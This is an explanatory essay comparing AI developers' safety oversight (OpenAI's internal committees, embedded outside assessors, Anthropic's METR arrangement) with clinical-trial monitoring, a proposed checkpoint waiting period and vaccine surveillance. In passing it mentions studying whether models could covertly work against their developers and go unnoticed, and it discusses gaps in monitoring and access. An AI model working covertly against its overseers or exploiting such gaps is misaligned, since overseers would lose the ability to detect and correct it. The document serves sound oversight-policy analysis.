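Two bodies review safety decisions at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of staff from across the company and advises management and the board. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI announced the committee in 2024, its members included the company's heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. It has since become a committee of directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who evaluated frontier models for the US government, will join the committee. Christiano used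 to work at OpenAI, and a clinical-trial committee would expect him to disclose that connection.

In 2024 OpenAI gave the committee of directors the power to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. The directors reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model that year and receive regular reports on current and future models. But they depend on staff for those reports, and their power over releases doesn't clearly extend to a checkpoint in the middle of training. In its November 2026 account of the process, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the directors. A clinical-trial charter would set a schedule for such reviews instead of leaving them optional.

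In the same month, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date. Transluce, which studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks on the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire, whose researchers analyse the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Anthropic had already given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk staff.

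The table compares these arrangements with a trial committee and with a proposed waiting period for new checkpoints.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Power to stop | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial monitoring committee | Outside experts, appointed and paid by the sponsor | All accumulating data, by treatment group | Advises; regulators can see a disagreement | Comparisons stay confidential during the trial |
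| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company staff | Internal evidence | Advises management | Through OpenAI's own documents |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors of the controlling foundation | Reports and briefings from staff | Can delay a release | Through OpenAI's own documents |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Outside organisation | Agreed models, periods and staff; training data and records of interventions | None | Two reports, with redactions |
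| METR at OpenAI | Outside organisation | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | None | Reports expected |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Outside organisation | Alignment tests and their results | None | Nothing on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Outside company working mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Model internals | None | Some findings |
| METR at Anthropic | Outside organisation | Similar to risk staff, without customer data, legal papers or model architecture | None | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
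| Waiting period (proposed) | Outside auditor, under a law | A fingerprint of the weights | Blocks internal use for a fixed time | Filing goes to the auditor |

Only the insiders have authority. The outsiders' lack of it is a weaker objection to the committee model than it seems, since trial committees have no formal authority either, but someone with power reads their advice. The published terms for the embedded assessors mostly cover what they may see and publish, with little about what a company must do with a finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in actual decisions.

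The four agreements also differ a good deal in independence. Goodfire works most directly on live training runs, so its work is the closest of the four to interim monitoring, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down. METR sets its own priorities within the selected run, though OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

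Critics have compared the agreements with Sam Altman's September 2026 pledge of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can suggest staff to interview but can speak only to those OpenAI has authorised, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired argued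 that this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. It also agreed not to request redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. Confidentiality is a fair concern, since trial committees also work in private. But full access matters more than early publication for monitoring a training run. A trial committee sees everything and publishes little until the end, whereas Apollo sees a selection and publishes a redacted version of it.

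Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer. The company can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, and its staff can share information with the METR team much as they would with a colleague. METR keeps the confidential material from its other researchers who work with Anthropic. This is the company's top tier of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. An independent reader would be most useful on capability thresholds for biological weapons, so it is a pity that the weaker terms apply there. Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

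### A fixed wait for every checkpoint

A minimum testing time could also protect the testing from pressure to continue. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer use a checkpoint internally only for safety testing until a set number of days after it files the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short string computed from the weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or many cooperating agents, take longer to appear.

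The rule would cover a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the exemption. Training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that developers would select fewer checkpoints for testing if the wait also blocked training.

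For a statistician, the filing is at least as valuable as the delay. It proves that the developer later used the same model it tested, and it leaves a dated list of candidates, which gives outsiders the count they lack when judging a single passing result. The list would be incomplete, since a developer could test a checkpoint informally, discard it and never file it. An auditor could mostly prevent this by requiring a hash before any dangerous-capability test.

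The ten-day wait guarantees time for tests, but it doesn't require the model to pass them or anybody to act on the results. It would therefore complement a committee, not replace one. Ten calendar days contain about seven business days, roughly a third of the period the EU Code describes as appropriate. A checkpoint cleared on day ten is also ten days behind the model still in training, which has not been cleared.

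Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of these waits using a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delay is small because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Gould and Bostock consider this a failure because Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. For someone who mainly wants time to test, the same result could be good news, because testing each new model for 60 days would slow progress only modestly. Both interpretations depend on a speculative forecast.

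elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, weigh delays of this kind against a limit on the share of computing power that companies may spend on making models more capable. The post finds the limit about as good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying only the public release while development and internal use go on. The warning also applies to committees. One that could hold up a release but not internal use would leave the developer working with a model that outsiders could not examine.

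### Continuous surveillance, as for vaccines

The way medicine monitors vaccines after approval suits some of the problem better than a committee does. Trials are too small to reveal rare side effects, so health authorities keep watching for them once a vaccine is in use. In the United States, the Vaccine Safety Datalink, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with several large healthcare organisations, checks medical records every week for a short list of outcomes chosen in advance. There is no blinding or randomisation. Analysts compare the number of cases after vaccination with the number in a comparison group or the number expected from past rates.

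They use a variant of Wald's sequential test. The original needs a specific alternative, such as a doubling of the risk, and the analysts rarely know how large an effect to look for. The variant uses whichever increase in risk best fits the data so far. If the past rate predicts μ cases by a given week and the records show c, a larger number, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

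The analysts also decide beforehand how long to watch. If they plan to stop when past rates predict a total of ten cases, an alarm limit of about 3.5 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5%. Suppose that past rates predict four cases so far. Ten actual cases would give a value of 3.2, below the limit, but 11 would give 4.1 and raise the alarm. A single test at that point would raise the alarm at nine cases, two fewer than continuous monitoring requires.

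*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Kulldorff and colleagues, 2011) described three years of this work on five vaccines. Nine of the ten alarms were spurious, with causes that included inaccurate past rates, changes in how doctors coded diagnoses, unsuitable comparison groups and chance. The tenth was real. A combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox caused about one more fever-related seizure in toddlers for every 2,300 doses than separate injections did, and the finding changed national policy.

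Although the system limited chance errors to 5%, 90% of its alarms were false, mostly because of bad baselines. It coped because an alarm led to an investigation, not to automatic withdrawal of the vaccine. An AI developer should expect similar false alarms if it compares a new model's count of misbehaviour flags with an older model's record, because a new monitor or a different mix of tasks would shift the count even if the model were no worse.

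The method fits a model whose weights have stopped changing and which employees or customers use every day. The flags then all bear on one stable question, the data arrive continuously, and the older model provides a baseline, which a training run lacks. The method could give a committee far better evidence than occasional test scores. It fits a training run much less well, for the same reason that trial cut-offs do. It also can't be the main defence against catastrophic misuse, because surveillance finds harm by counting people who have already suffered it. That is tolerable for a rare seizure from which most children recover fully, but not for finding out that a model can help make a pandemic virus.

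Vaccine surveillance also has the advantage that healthcare organisations hold the medical records, so the manufacturer can't withhold them or decide which cases count. An AI developer, by contrast, holds the logs, runs the monitors and defines what counts as a flag. Outsiders could apply the same sequential test only if the developer continuously sent them the counts and told them every time it changed the monitor.
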